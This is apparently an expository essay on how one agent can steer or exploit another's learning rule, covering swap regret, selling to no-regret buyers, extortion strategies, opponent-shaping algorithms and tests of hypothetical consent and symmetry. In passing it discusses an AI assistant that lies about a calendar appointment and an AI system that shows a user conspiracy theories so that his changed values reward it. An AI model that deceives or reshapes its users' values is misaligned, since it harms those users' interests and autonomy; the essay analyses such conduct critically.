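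The learner's total is 0. No single action would have earned more, so its external regret is also 0. Its swap regret is 450, because Middle would have earned 1 in each of the 450 rounds when the learner played Right. The learner avoided Middle because of 500 losses it would have suffered by playing it in the first half, which were no longer relevant. In the terms of the previous section, the shaper created an error in the learner's estimate of Middle and then profited from it.

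This shaping can pass the Pareto test. If the shaper had committed to playing Up half the time, the learner would have played Right and also averaged 0, so compared with that outcome, the shaper gains 0.9 a round and the learner loses nothing. But if the shaper had committed to always playing Up, the learner would have earned 0.1 a round. Earning more than the Stackelberg value shows how a shaper made its profit, but how much the learner lost again depends on the baseline.

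### Why swap regret protects the learner

Deng and colleagues also prove that a shaper can't average more than $V$ in the long run against a learner without swap regret. To see why, take all the rounds in which the learner played some action $b$, and let $\alpha^b$ be the shaper's average mixture of moves in those rounds. If another action would have done clearly better against $\alpha^b$, the learner could have gained by swapping $b$ for it, so a learner without swap regret makes such mistakes in only a vanishing share of rounds. In the other rounds, $b$ is a best response to $\alpha^b$, so by the definition of $V$ the shaper averages at most $V$.

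Hartline explains how such a learner would escape in the Up-then-Down game. For each action, it keeps a separate record of the rounds in which it plays that action. When it switches to Right, the new record contains only rounds with Down, so Middle looks better almost at once. This protection isn't hard to obtain, because a known construction turns any algorithm without external regret into one without swap regret.

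Having no external regret is enough to make a learner non-manipulable in games with a constant total payoff, such as matching pennies, and in games where the learner has only two actions. With two actions, the only swap that isn't a switch to a single action is to exchange the two, and the gain from that is the sum of the gains from the two single switches. In general, though, low swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) describes it as exactly the property that makes a learner non-manipulable in games where each player picks from a list of actions.

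The guarantee concerns the long run and can take effect very slowly. In an example of Hartline's, the shaper gets 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and the learner gets $\varepsilon$ if it plays Right against Up. All other payoffs are 0. The Stackelberg value is 0, but a learner with average swap regret $r \le \varepsilon$ may play Left often enough to give the shaper $r/\varepsilon$ a round. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $r = 0.005$, the shaper can get 0.5 a round while the learner loses only 0.005 a round through its mistakes. Calling this a serious wrong to the learner would be odd.

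### Selling to a learning buyer

Auctions offer a more realistic version of the Up-then-Down strategy. Many advertisers let software learn how to bid, and an empirical study found that bidding on Microsoft's search engine Bing was largely consistent with no-regret learning. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) considers a seller who offers one item per round to a single no-regret buyer. The item's value to the buyer varies at random. In the main example, it is 1/4 in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter and 1 in the remaining quarter. The buyer knows the current value and keeps a separate record of what each bid has earned at each value.

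The best fixed price earns the seller 1/4 a round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. Suppose instead that for the first 600 rounds the seller gives the item away to anyone who bids 1, and after that charges these bidders 1. A buyer whose value is 1/2 gains 1/2 in each free round and loses 1/2 in each later round, so the total gain from bidding 1 stays positive until the very end. At a value of 1/4, the buyer gains 1/4 in each free round and loses 3/4 in each later round, and so stops bidding 1 after round 800. The seller therefore sells in every round from 601 to 800 and in about half of the rounds after that, for a total of 400.

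| Seller's scheme | Revenue over 1,200 rounds |
|---|---|
| Best fixed price | 300 |
| Minimum bid that falls over time, to a buyer that never bids above the item's value | 350 |
| Free for 600 rounds, then a price of 1 | 400 |
| A refined version of the free offer, with more possible bids | almost 600 |

The items are worth 600 to the buyer in total, so the refined scheme leaves the buyer with almost nothing. It works against any mean-based buyer and for any distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

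Braverman and colleagues also describe a learning rule that resists exploitation. A buyer with a value of 1/2 would have done better to bid as it would have with a value of 1/4 and stop at round 800. If the rule also avoids regret about not having bid as it would have at a lower value, the seller can earn essentially no more than it would by charging the best fixed price.

Braverman and colleagues argue that the exploited buyer's overpaying looks irrational only to someone who knows the seller's plan. The buyer can't tell whether a run of high prices is permanent or an anomaly. Reacting faster is also risky. Hartline shows this with a learner that always plays the action with the best record so far. If the payoffs alternate in the wrong way, this learner earns nothing, although playing either action throughout would have earned a payoff in half of the rounds. A slow learning rule gives some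 protection against noise and against opponents who want to provoke a reaction, so whether its slowness is a defect depends on the shaper it meets.

### Signals that change their meaning

A shaper can do the same with information. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) studies a sender who sees whether the state is A or B, each equally likely, and sends a signal to a learning receiver. The receiver chooses Left, Middle or Right and has the same payoffs as the learner in the game above, with A in place of Up and B in place of Down. The sender gets 2 if the receiver plays Right in state B, −2 if it plays Middle or Right in state A, and 0 otherwise. Against a rational receiver who knows what the signals mean, the sender can get at most 0.

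In the first half of the game, the sender uses signal 1 for A and signal 2 for B. A mean-based receiver learns to answer signal 1 with Left. In the second half, the sender uses signal 1 for B and a new signal 3 for A. After signal 1, Left soon loses its small lead, but Middle still has a bad record from the first half, so the receiver plays Right. This happens in about a quarter of all rounds, and the sender averages about 1/2. (Lin and Chen's own scheme uses only two signals and swaps their meanings. The third signal avoids the loss that their payoff table implies when the receiver plays Middle in state A.)

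A receiver that has no swap regret, counted separately for each signal, prevents this. Writing $U^*$ for the sender's Stackelberg value, Lin and Chen show that the sender's achievable average lies between

$$U^* - \Theta\!\left(\sqrt{R_{\text{swap}}/T}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad U^* + O\!\left(R_{\text{swap}}/T\right).$$

Up to constants that depend on the game, a sender facing a receiver with an average swap regret of 0.01 can exceed $U^*$ by at most about 0.01, but may fall about 0.1 short of it. The shortfall can be larger because a receiver with average regret $\delta$ can make mistakes of size $\sqrt{\delta}$ with probability $\sqrt{\delta}$, and each mistake may reduce the sender's payoff far more than the receiver's. The upper limit holds even if the sender knows the receiver's algorithm and changes its signals over time.

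### Private information, several learners and hard computations

The theorems so far assume that the learner has no private information. When it has some, as in the auction, a learner without ordinary swap regret can still lose more than it would to a committed opponent. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues address this problem with *profile swap regret*, which they define for a broad class of two-player games that includes auctions, poker and bargaining. A learner holds the other player to the Stackelberg value if and only if it keeps its profile swap regret low, and they give an efficient algorithm for keeping it low. However, calculating profile swap regret from a record of play is NP-hard, so an outside auditor may be unable to check afterwards whether the learner was protected.

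With several learners, protecting each one individually isn't enough. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers on an online marketplace whose owner knows much more than any of them. Even if every seller's algorithm has no swap regret, the owner may earn more by changing its behaviour over time than by using any fixed strategy. The paper constructs algorithms that protect the sellers jointly, without requiring them to share random numbers. These algorithms have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and the paper proves that, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, no efficient alternative exists in general.

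*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) points out that a learner with a limited budget can no longer guarantee low regret, and replaces the Stackelberg value with a version that accounts for the budget.

Computational difficulty can also limit a shaper. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove that finding a nearly optimal way to steer a mean-based learner is NP-hard in general, even for a shaper that knows the learning rule exactly. The result covers exponential weights and several other common rules. It offers the learner little protection, because a shaper doesn't need the best possible plan and can use a simple one such as Up-then-Down, which takes one line to describe.

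Protecting a learner against manipulation can also help a shaper that only wants to commit to a strategy, because a learner that responds reliably is easier to predict. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which a shaper can find its best commitment against a no-swap-regret learner in a number of rounds polynomial in the number of actions, but needs exponentially many against a mean-based learner. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) starts from this gap and looks for other kinds of learner against which a shaper can find a good commitment quickly.

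### Commitment can be just as lopsided

A shaper that stays within the Stackelberg value may still take almost all the gains from trade. If a buyer values an item at 1/2 in every round, a seller who always asks 0.49 keeps 98 per cent of the gains. A fully rational buyer would also pay this price.

Similarly, Lin and Chen's results imply that the prosecutor from the previous section doesn't need a binding commitment if the judge learns from experience, because she responds to what he has consistently done. If she has no swap regret, he can't do better than his original scheme, but that scheme already left her with nothing to gain from the evidence.

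People outside the game may also have a complaint. Hartline describes markets in which one seller commits to a high price, the others respond with fairly high prices, and all the sellers earn more at the customers' expense. He leaves open whether this is collusion, and notes that no one can tell from the data whether a seller is doing this or has set a high price out of ignorance. Staying within the Stackelberg value thus rules out the complaint that the shaper took advantage of how the learner learns, but it doesn't answer the questions about fair division.

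### Regret ignores how the shaper would have reacted

Regret compares alternatives while holding the other player's moves fixed, which is misleading if that player would have moved differently. Suppose a learner cooperates with tit-for-tat for 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. It earns 300. Defecting against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500, so its external regret is 200. But tit-for-tat would have retaliated, so constant defection would have earned 5 + 99 = 104.

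*Policy regret* takes the reaction into account. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, define it as

$$R_{\text{policy}} = \max_{b}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(b,\dots,b) - \sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(b_1,\dots,b_t),$$

where $u_t$ is the learner's payoff in round $t$ as a function of all its moves so far, including the effect of earlier moves on the other player.

| Learner's play against tit-for-tat, 100 rounds | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
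|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Always defects | 104 | 0 | 196 |

Arora and colleagues prove that against some opponents, any play with low regret of one kind has high regret of the other. They also show that this conflict disappears if both players use no-regret algorithms that respond only gradually to recent moves. Tit-for-tat doesn't meet this condition, because a single defection completely changes its next move.

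Each time a learner cooperates in this game, it adds at least 1 to its external regret, so a learner without external regret has to defect in almost every round. This protects it from DUOS, but it also means tit-for-tat cannot teach it to cooperate. By contrast, the naive learners in the LOLA experiments treat the other player's policy as fixed, rather than its individual moves, so they can account for retaliation within an episode but not for how the shaper will change its policy between episodes.

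Recent papers try to fix this measure. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) considers opponents that react only to the learner's most recent policies. It compares the learner with the best fixed policy, given how the opponent would have responded to that policy. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) uses a comparison in which a change in one round also affects the losses in all later rounds. But low policy regret does not protect a learner from extortion, because full cooperation is the best response to a fixed extortioner.

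### The limit in repeated games

Most of these theorems also define the Stackelberg value for the *stage game*, the single round that the players repeat. In the prisoner's dilemma, this value is 1, because a rational learner defects in a single round whatever the shaper has committed to. If earning more than 1 counted as exploiting the partner's learning rule, tit-for-tat would qualify, because it earns 3 with a cooperative partner.

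The limit therefore has to allow for commitments to a strategy for the whole repeated game. If the game is long and the learner is patient, a committed shaper can earn close to the highest payoff that still leaves the learner with what it can guarantee itself. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, this maximum is about 4.33, which an extortioner approaches as χ grows. The same reasoning gives the limits for the other games.

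| Case | Most a committed player can earn | Shaper earned |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies, language models | 0 | 0.99 |
| Chicken, language models | 3 | 2.98 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with 4 for a lone defector, language models | 3.67 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with 5 for a lone defector, DUOS | 4.33 | 3.96 |
| The same game, χ = 3 extortioner | 4.33 | 3.73 |

In matching pennies, all of the shaper's profit comes from the learner's learning rule, but hardly anyone would object to that in an open contest. In Chicken, the shaper takes three-quarters of the total payoff, but a driver known to always go straight could get as much from a fully rational opponent. In the third case, the shaper must get at least 0.29 per round from the learning rule.

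DUOS stays below its limit, although its learner would have done better by always defecting. The shaper's payoff alone doesn't show this, because the shaper didn't gain everything the learner lost. A more direct check is to freeze the shaper's strategy and let the learner adapt to it. When Lee and colleagues did this with DUOS, the learner mostly stopped cooperating. If the shaper were frozen at Down in the Up-then-Down game, the learner would soon play Middle and the shaper would get −2 a round. A ZD extortioner would lose nothing, because its strategy is already fixed.

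## The learner's hypothetical consent

A ZD extortioner could publish its strategy without losing anything, whereas DUOS would lose most of its profit if the learner knew its plan. This suggests testing whether a learner that understood the shaping would agree to it. A naive learner can't agree to anything, so the test has to use *hypothetical consent*, the agreement an agent would give under specified conditions.

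The test is incomplete until someone fills in three blanks:

> Would \_\_\_ , knowing \_\_\_ , accept the influence rather than \_\_\_ ?

The first blank is who consents, which could be the learner as it is now, the learner after the shaping, or the person the learner acts for. The second is the information available, and the third is the alternative. The table shows what happens to the χ = 3 extortioner, which leaves a cooperating learner with a payoff of 1.91 per round.

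| Who consents | Knowing what | Rather than | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner now | The extortioner will never change | Mutual defection, worth 1 | Accepts |
| The learner now | The extortioner will move to equal terms if refused for long enough | Refusing, then earning 3 | Refuses, if the game is long |
| The learner afterwards | Its own record of play | Going back to defection, worth 1 | Accepts |
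| The person it acts for, before play | The other side will adapt to the learner it meets | Sending a learner that insists on equal terms, worth 3 | Refuses |

If a learner's only alternative is mutual defection, it would accept almost anything, so the hypothetical consent test adds little to the Pareto test. Information matters mainly because it can reveal a better alternative.

In an example from *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021), a proposer with $10 offers either an even split or $8 for itself and $2 for the responder, who always accepts an even split. Let $f$ be the probability of an even offer and $a$ the probability that the responder accepts an uneven one. The responder's payoff rises with $a$ at the rate $2(1-f)$, so a naive responder raises $a$ whenever $f$ is below 1. The proposer's payoff rises with $f$ at the rate $5-8a$, which is positive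 when $a$ is below 5/8. A LOLA responder that looks far enough ahead therefore lowers $a$ in some situations to make even offers more attractive. The two responders have the same payoffs but can give different answers to the same offer, because only the LOLA responder considers how the proposer will react.

### Choosing a learning rule

The person a learner acts for can often decide how it learns. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, treat this decision as a move in a game against other designers, since nothing guarantees that agents from different designers will learn in the same way. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, call the people who deploy the agents *principals*. In their *learning game*, each principal submits a learning algorithm $\sigma_i$, which turns the history of play into a policy, and receives its agent's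 long-run average reward $V_i(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$. A *learning equilibrium* is a pair of algorithms from which neither principal can gain by switching alone:

$$V_1(\sigma_1',\sigma_2)\le V_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2),\qquad V_2(\sigma_1,\sigma_2')\le V_2(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)\qquad\text{for all }\sigma_1',\sigma_2'.$$

Brafman and Tennenholtz require this to hold for every payoff table in a given class, because the designers may not know which game their agents will play.

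Learning equilibrium gives consent one precise meaning. At such an equilibrium, a principal that discovers the other's learning algorithm has no reason to replace its own. Two naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma don't meet this condition, because either principal would do better by switching to an algorithm that shapes the other's learning.

Suppose each principal can send a naive learner or an *unyielding* one, which settles on its terms before play and never changes them. (A rule that ignores experience still fits the definition of a learning algorithm.) Let the terms be χ = 3 in the unyielding learner's favour. The long-run payoffs, with A's first, are:

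| | B sends a naive learner | B sends an unyielding learner |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends a naive learner** | 1, 1 | 1.91, 3.73 |
| **A sends an unyielding learner** | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 |

Each principal wants to send an unyielding learner against a naive one and a naive learner against an unyielding one, so the choice of learning rule becomes a game of Chicken. In two of its equilibria, one principal sends an unyielding learner and the other sends a naive one. In the third, each principal sends an unyielding learner with probability 3/4 and has an expected payoff of about 1.68.

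If A has sent a naive learner and B an unyielding one, A can't gain by switching, so in the equilibrium sense A consents to the extortion. But if A could choose first and B could see the choice, A would send an unyielding learner and get 3.73. A therefore consents only because B had already committed.

The two sides also cannot both profit from committing. *The Danger Of Arrogance* (2024) studies games in which two players are not in equilibrium when each uses its best commitment strategy, and uses these games to explain why several shaping algorithms do badly against copies of themselves. In the table, each principal does best by committing to an unyielding learner, but two unyielding learners get only 1 each.

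The result changes if the unyielding learner insists on equal terms by playing tit-for-tat. It then earns 3 against a naive learner and 3 against its own kind, so neither principal can lose by sending it instead of a naive learner. But being known not to yield helps only if the other side can still adapt. Against a fixed χ = 3 extortioner, both sides end up with 1, and the principal would have done better with a naive learner.

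If a principal can visibly choose its learner beforehand, the effect may be strong. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) describes classes of *unbending* strategies, against which extortion backfires. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) examines one that an optimisation algorithm found for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. An extortioner facing it does best by setting χ to 1, and loses more the higher it sets χ. A principal that could visibly send such a learner would thus reject χ = 3 and still accept tit-for-tat. This is the most useful way to specify hypothetical consent, because it separates extortion from reciprocity even though a naive learner complies with both.

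### Can principals find rules they would all accept?

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that suitable algorithms exist if each agent can see both agents' moves and payoffs. With $k$ actions each, the agents first try all $k^2$ combinations, which takes four rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. They then calculate an equilibrium and play it, each punishing the other for any departure. Departing must stop benefiting an agent after a number of rounds that is polynomial in $k$, so that the threat is near enough to matter. Tennenholtz (2012), in *Robust Learning Equilibrium*, adds that the algorithms should recover if agents fail to follow them for a while.

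Clifton and Riché also want the equilibrium to maximise some measure of joint welfare. Their *learning tit-for-tat* agent trains one policy to maximise the sum of both rewards and another to minimise the other agent's reward. After each episode, it tests statistically whether the other agent's moves are consistent with a learner that is also maximising the sum. If they aren't, it punishes for one episode. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from 0 to −3, two such agents learned to cooperate. An exploiter that simulated the test and defected only when it expected to go undetected also learned to cooperate. Against a naive selfish learner, the agent's punishments left the agent itself with low payoffs.

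Clifton and Riché then let two principals choose how much evidence of defection their agents would need before punishing it. The second principal could also choose an exploiter. Over 4,000 rounds, the equilibrium gave the principals payoffs of −1.23 and −1.08, with the second principal sending an exploiter 12 per cent of the time. Mutual defection would have given each −2. The first principal therefore does well to send a cooperative agent, even knowing that the agent may face some exploitation.

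Such agreement is harder to reach when learners can observe little about each other. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that an efficient learning equilibrium doesn't always exist if players can't see each other's payoffs. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) describes a learning rule that uses only a player's own moves and payoffs and leads to the highest total welfare when everyone follows it, then shows that a single player can exploit the others by switching rules. It also proves that no rule of this kind can both guarantee the highest total welfare and leave every player without a reason to switch. Principals limited to such rules may each approve of the cooperative outcome and still be unwilling to send the learner that would produce it.

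### Would the influence survive disclosure?

The *disclosure test* is whether the influence would still work if the learner knew about it. It is more lenient than some definitions of manipulation, which count covertness itself as a fault, because it rules out only influence that depends on secrecy.

An open incentive should pass the test of hypothetical consent. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers an outside party that steers no-regret learners to a chosen equilibrium by paying them for certain actions and sending them signals. An agent that knew the aim would still want the money. But the outside party first has to learn what the agents want by varying the payments and watching how they respond. An agent that understood this stage might pretend to need larger payments, so the method could pass the test when it steers the agents but fail it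 when it learns their preferences.

The assistant that lied about its calendar fails the hypothetical consent test, since nobody would give up a booked hour for an appointment they knew was invented. The Up-then-Down strategy also fails. The shaper hides none of its moves, but the strategy depends on the learner not expecting the switch.

An announced ZD strategy passes the consent test in theory if it is actually fixed. The evidence from people is mixed. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched students with extortionate or generous computer programs. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, the game lasted 60 rounds, and the students were told only that they had an opponent. The probabilities it lists for the two extortionate programs correspond to χ = 3 and χ =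 1.5. The students did not cooperate fully with the extortionate programs, which lowered their own earnings but lowered the programs' earnings more. The generous programs earned more overall than the extortionate ones.

By contrast, extortion earned more than generosity in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, where people knew they were playing a computer. Telling people this may even help an extortioner. The comparison is rough, though, because the length of play also mattered and people weren't told the computer's strategy.

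D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that people who tried to extort each other succeeded only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player would change strategy after learning the other's, so this kind of extortion passes the disclosure test almost by definition.

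Hutter's agents have a form of disclosure built in, because each can predict how the other will play against it. They learn from round to round, but each round is a separate prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives each agent 30. Naive learners still end up defecting. LOLA agents usually learn to cooperate if the other is going to, so their influence on each other doesn't depend on secrecy. Pairs with a well-chosen look-ahead scored about 29.8 each.

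In Chicken, transparency lets an agent win by visibly committing to go straight. Hutter varied $\eta$, the size of the step that each LOLA agent expects the other to take. Against an agent with $\eta=10$, an agent with $\eta=3$ scored 39.39, close to the 40 for going straight while the other driver swerves, and its opponent scored 1.00. Two agents with $\eta=3$ averaged 21.17, close to the 20 that naive learners average. With a cruder version of the algorithm and a large $\eta$, both agents went straight and scored −30, each apparently expecting the other to give way.

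The disclosure test therefore detects deception but not coercion. A threat works only if the target knows about it, so the punisher that holds a learner's payoff to 0 per round passes the test. The test can also be too strict. A buyer who would pay $200 for a phone may get it for less by not revealing this, and few people would call that illegitimate.

### A hypothetical contract is no contract

A more basic objection is that consent nobody gave can't justify anything. John Rawls had based principles of justice on a contract people would make under imagined conditions, and Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, rather than a weaker kind. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares appealing to hypothetical consent to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water under other conditions.

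Enoch sets out a second objection, that hypothetical consent is redundant. An unconscious patient would agree to a blood transfusion because she wants to live, but that wish already seems a good enough reason to treat her. Similarly, if a learner would accept tit-for-tat because it yields 3 instead of 1, one could justify the influence by citing the payoffs alone.

Enoch answers the second objection by pointing out that different reasons can support the same consent. The patient might consent because she wants to see her family or finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible whatever her reason, the fact that she would agree explains more than any one reason does. Similarly, a substance's solubility can explain what it does in a cell, even though different physical structures can make a substance soluble.

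Enoch's reply to Dworkin depends on why actual consent matters. Two unconscious patients might both refuse a transfusion if they were awake, one because of Christian Scientist beliefs and the other because of a fear of needles he wishes he didn't have. Treating the first patient seems worse, even if surviving would be equally good for both. Enoch explains the difference by *nonalienation*, the concern that people's lives should fit the commitments they identify with. Hypothetical consent can serve this concern because it can reveal what those commitments are.

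Hypothetical consent can't serve *sovereignty*, the concern that certain decisions are a person's own to make. In Enoch's example, a father asks for the salt and his daughter withholds it for the sake of his health. His deepest commitments aren't at stake, but the decision is his, and it doesn't matter what he would have chosen under other conditions.

If an agent's owner has refused a shaper's influence, or if the shaper could easily have asked, hypothetical consent doesn't settle whether the influence is legitimate, because the owner is entitled to decide. If nobody can ask, the owner's commitments still matter. Suppose two owners would each get 1.91 by giving in to an extortioner and 1 by refusing, but one has long been committed to never giving in. Steering that owner's agent into giving in is more objectionable. Hypothetical consent can account for this difference, which a test of outcomes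 would miss because the payoffs are identical.

### Desperate parties

The worse an agent's alternative, the more it will agree to. A learner that otherwise expects mutual defection would accept even χ = 100, and one that faces the punisher would accept 0 a round. The patient who promises 90 per cent of future earnings for a $10 drug consents with full information.

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, starts from the view that consent is extremely important and often suspicious. One way to respect both points is to restrict the third blank. Ruling out alternatives that the shaper created handles the punisher, and letting the principal choose a learning rule beforehand handles much of ZD extortion. Neither restriction helps Joe, who was already stranded in a snowstorm when Jane came along. To say that he wouldn't consent to her price under suitable conditions, we have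 to imagine a second rescuer or a fair price, and the verdict then depends mostly on that benchmark of fairness.

### Approval that the shaping creates

Asking the learner afterwards is risky if the shaping changed what it values. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. By his original values, each showing is worth −100. The first one turns him into a believer, and by his new values each showing is worth +100. A system that scores each step by Bob's values at the time gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 from three showings. The original Bob would score them at −300 and the later Bob at +300. If the later Bob's approval counted as consent, the influence would be justified by approval that it had itself produced.

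Relying on the original self doesn't always work either. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate it if he became one. An assistant that follows his original values would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became. The original values can also be the bad ones. If Bob starts out as a believer, a system that follows his original values will keep him a believer.

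Carroll and colleagues propose that influence is *unambiguously desirable* if every self that the person could become prefers it to the system doing nothing. Let $\theta$ stand for a possible set of values, $\pi$ for the system's policy and $EU_\theta$ for the expected total reward by those values. The condition is

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{nothing}})\qquad\text{for every reachable }\theta.$$

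This prevents the influence from creating its own approval, because the original self also has to agree. But it can be extremely restrictive. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets the requirement, and Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight objectives they compare either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. They also note that the same numbers can describe influence that seems good. If the system played Bach to someone who disliked it at first and came to love it, most people would not object, so the formal structure alone doesn't distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

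Their model leaves out explicit preferences about which values to have. Enoch uses such preferences to distinguish the Christian Scientist from the patient who wishes he weren't afraid of needles. Adding them would help with Bob if he wanted not to become a believer, but it wouldn't settle the matter, because the later Bob may be equally glad that he became one. Enoch doubts that later approval is what counts. In his view, the two patients would still differ even if the Christian Scientist was later happy with the transfusion.

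This problem doesn't arise for most learners in shaping experiments, because their payoffs don't change. The learner that DUOS shapes ends up cooperating almost all the time, but by its own payoffs the result is still worse than mutual defection, so its cooperation shouldn't be read as approval. When a learner has only one set of values, unambiguous desirability only requires that it do at least as well as it would if the shaper did nothing.

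### Does a reward maximiser have a will?

Enoch's defence of hypothetical consent requires an agent with commitments that it identifies with. A naive learner has a payoff function and an update rule, but it has no desires about its desires, and no decisions that are its own to make in the way that the decision about salt is the father's. Saying that it would consent to an outcome seems to mean only that the outcome has a higher payoff. If so, the objection that consent adds nothing succeeds.

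The natural reply is to ask the principal instead. Principals can have commitments, and they decide which learner to send. Their interests can also differ from the learner's reward, as when a principal gives a learner a surrogate goal, so the principal's answer may not match the one implied by the learner's reward function.

If the learner has no principal, hypothetical consent adds to the tests of outcome only if the learner has commitments of its own. Language models can at least answer when asked whether they agree to something, but their agreement is weak evidence of such commitments when they accept most offers.

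## Symmetry between shaper and learner

The *symmetry test* is whether the shaper's way of influencing the learner would remain acceptable, and lead to a good outcome, if the learner could influence the shaper in the same way. We can apply this test even to a naive learner, which may have no commitments to consult.

The outcome is the easier part to measure. Let $V(m,m')$ be the payoff to an agent using method $m$ against one using $m'$. The test uses $V(m,m)$, which should at least match the naive outcome and preferably come close to the best payoff both agents can get at once.

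| Method | User's payoff, other's payoff | Each agent's payoff if both use it |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, against a naive learner | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Fixed χ = 3 extortion, against a naive learner | 3.73, 1.91 | 1 |
| M-FOS, against a naive learner | 3.88, 1.08 | 2.99 |
| Always going to one's favourite composer | 2, 1 | 0 |

M-FOS leaves a naive learner with almost nothing, yet it passes the symmetry test if its method is described as maximising payoff over the other agent's learning, because two agents that both do this do well together. It fails if the method is described as what M-FOS does to a naive learner, which is to get it to cooperate while giving little back, because two agents can't both succeed at that. The objection is to how M-FOS treats the naive learner, which gains nothing from the fact that two M-FOS agents would treat each other well.

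The verdict also depends on the game. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* describes a tandem whose riders face opposite ways, each finding it easier to pedal forwards. If they pedal with forces $x$ and $y$, their payoffs are

$$V^1=-(x+y)^2+2x,\qquad V^2=-(x+y)^2+2y.$$

Two naive learners settle where $x+y=1$, for a total payoff of 0. Two LOLA agents each pedal harder, expecting the other to ease off. With a look-ahead step of 0.1, they settle where $x+y\approx1.31$, and the total payoff falls to −0.82. Hutter found that a LOLA rider can exploit one that uses SOS, the more cautious rule proposed in the same paper, but that two SOS riders do better than two LOLA riders, so choosing between the rules is itself a prisoner's dilemma. LOLA therefore fails the symmetry test here, although two LOLA agents teach each other tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

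### From mutual extortion to cooperation

Two fixed extortioners get stuck at mutual defection, but two agents that have learned to extort can go on learning. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues studied such agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. Their *learning-aware* agents are shapers that maximise their payoff over a series of the partner's updates.

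Trained against naive learners, these agents learned to extort them, even when they started out defecting all the time. Their learned policies closely resembled ZD extortion strategies. Meulemans and colleagues then trained two such extortioners against each other, and both became cooperative.

A learning-aware agent can't watch its equal go through a series of quick updates, so against that partner it follows its ordinary payoff gradient, as a naive learner would. An extortion strategy makes cooperation profitable for anyone who follows that gradient. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose that two χ = 3 extortioners are stuck in mutual defection and one of them cooperates once. Both then follow their strategies until they are defecting again. Let $G$ be the cooperator's total gain over 1 a round, and $H$ the other player's. The other player's strategy enforces $H=3G$. The cooperator's strategy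 has to bring its probability of cooperating back from 1 to 0, which takes a total imbalance of −26:

$$G-3H=-26,\qquad H=3G\quad\Rightarrow\quad G=3.25,\quad H=9.75.$$

A player who cooperates gains 3.25 units, even though the other gains three times as much. This is true for both players, so both start to cooperate more after mutual defection, and neither remains a strict extortioner. Against a constant defector, cooperating would have lost the player 1 unit.

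### Why groups need both kinds of agent

Meulemans and colleagues also trained learning-aware agents in groups. If an agent spends a share $p$ of its training with naive learners and the rest with another learning-aware agent, its update follows

$$p\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\bar V^1_{\text{naive}}+(1-p)\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2),$$

where $\bar V^1_{\text{naive}}$ is its total payoff over a naive learner's series of updates. The first term pulls the agent out of mutual defection and towards extortion. Once its equals extort too, the second term pulls it away from extortion and towards cooperation.

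Mixed groups reached cooperation, even when they started out defecting almost constantly, but groups made up only of learning-aware agents ended up defecting. In those groups $p=0$, so the update doesn't reward agents for shaping each other, and they learn much as naive learners do. The two extortioners also had $p=0$ once they met, but they had already learned strategies that reward cooperation.

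Strict tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium in a mixed group either. Agents that started with it moved away from it because another strategy shaped naive learners faster, but they still cooperated fully with each other.

Cooperation may also decay if nothing continues to reward shaping. In Hutter's prisoner's dilemma between agents that can predict each other, naive learners that started as reliable reciprocators cooperated at first, but their cooperation began to break down after a few hundred updates. Each did slightly better by cooperating unconditionally, which weakened the other's reason to cooperate. LOLA agents that started the same way kept cooperating.

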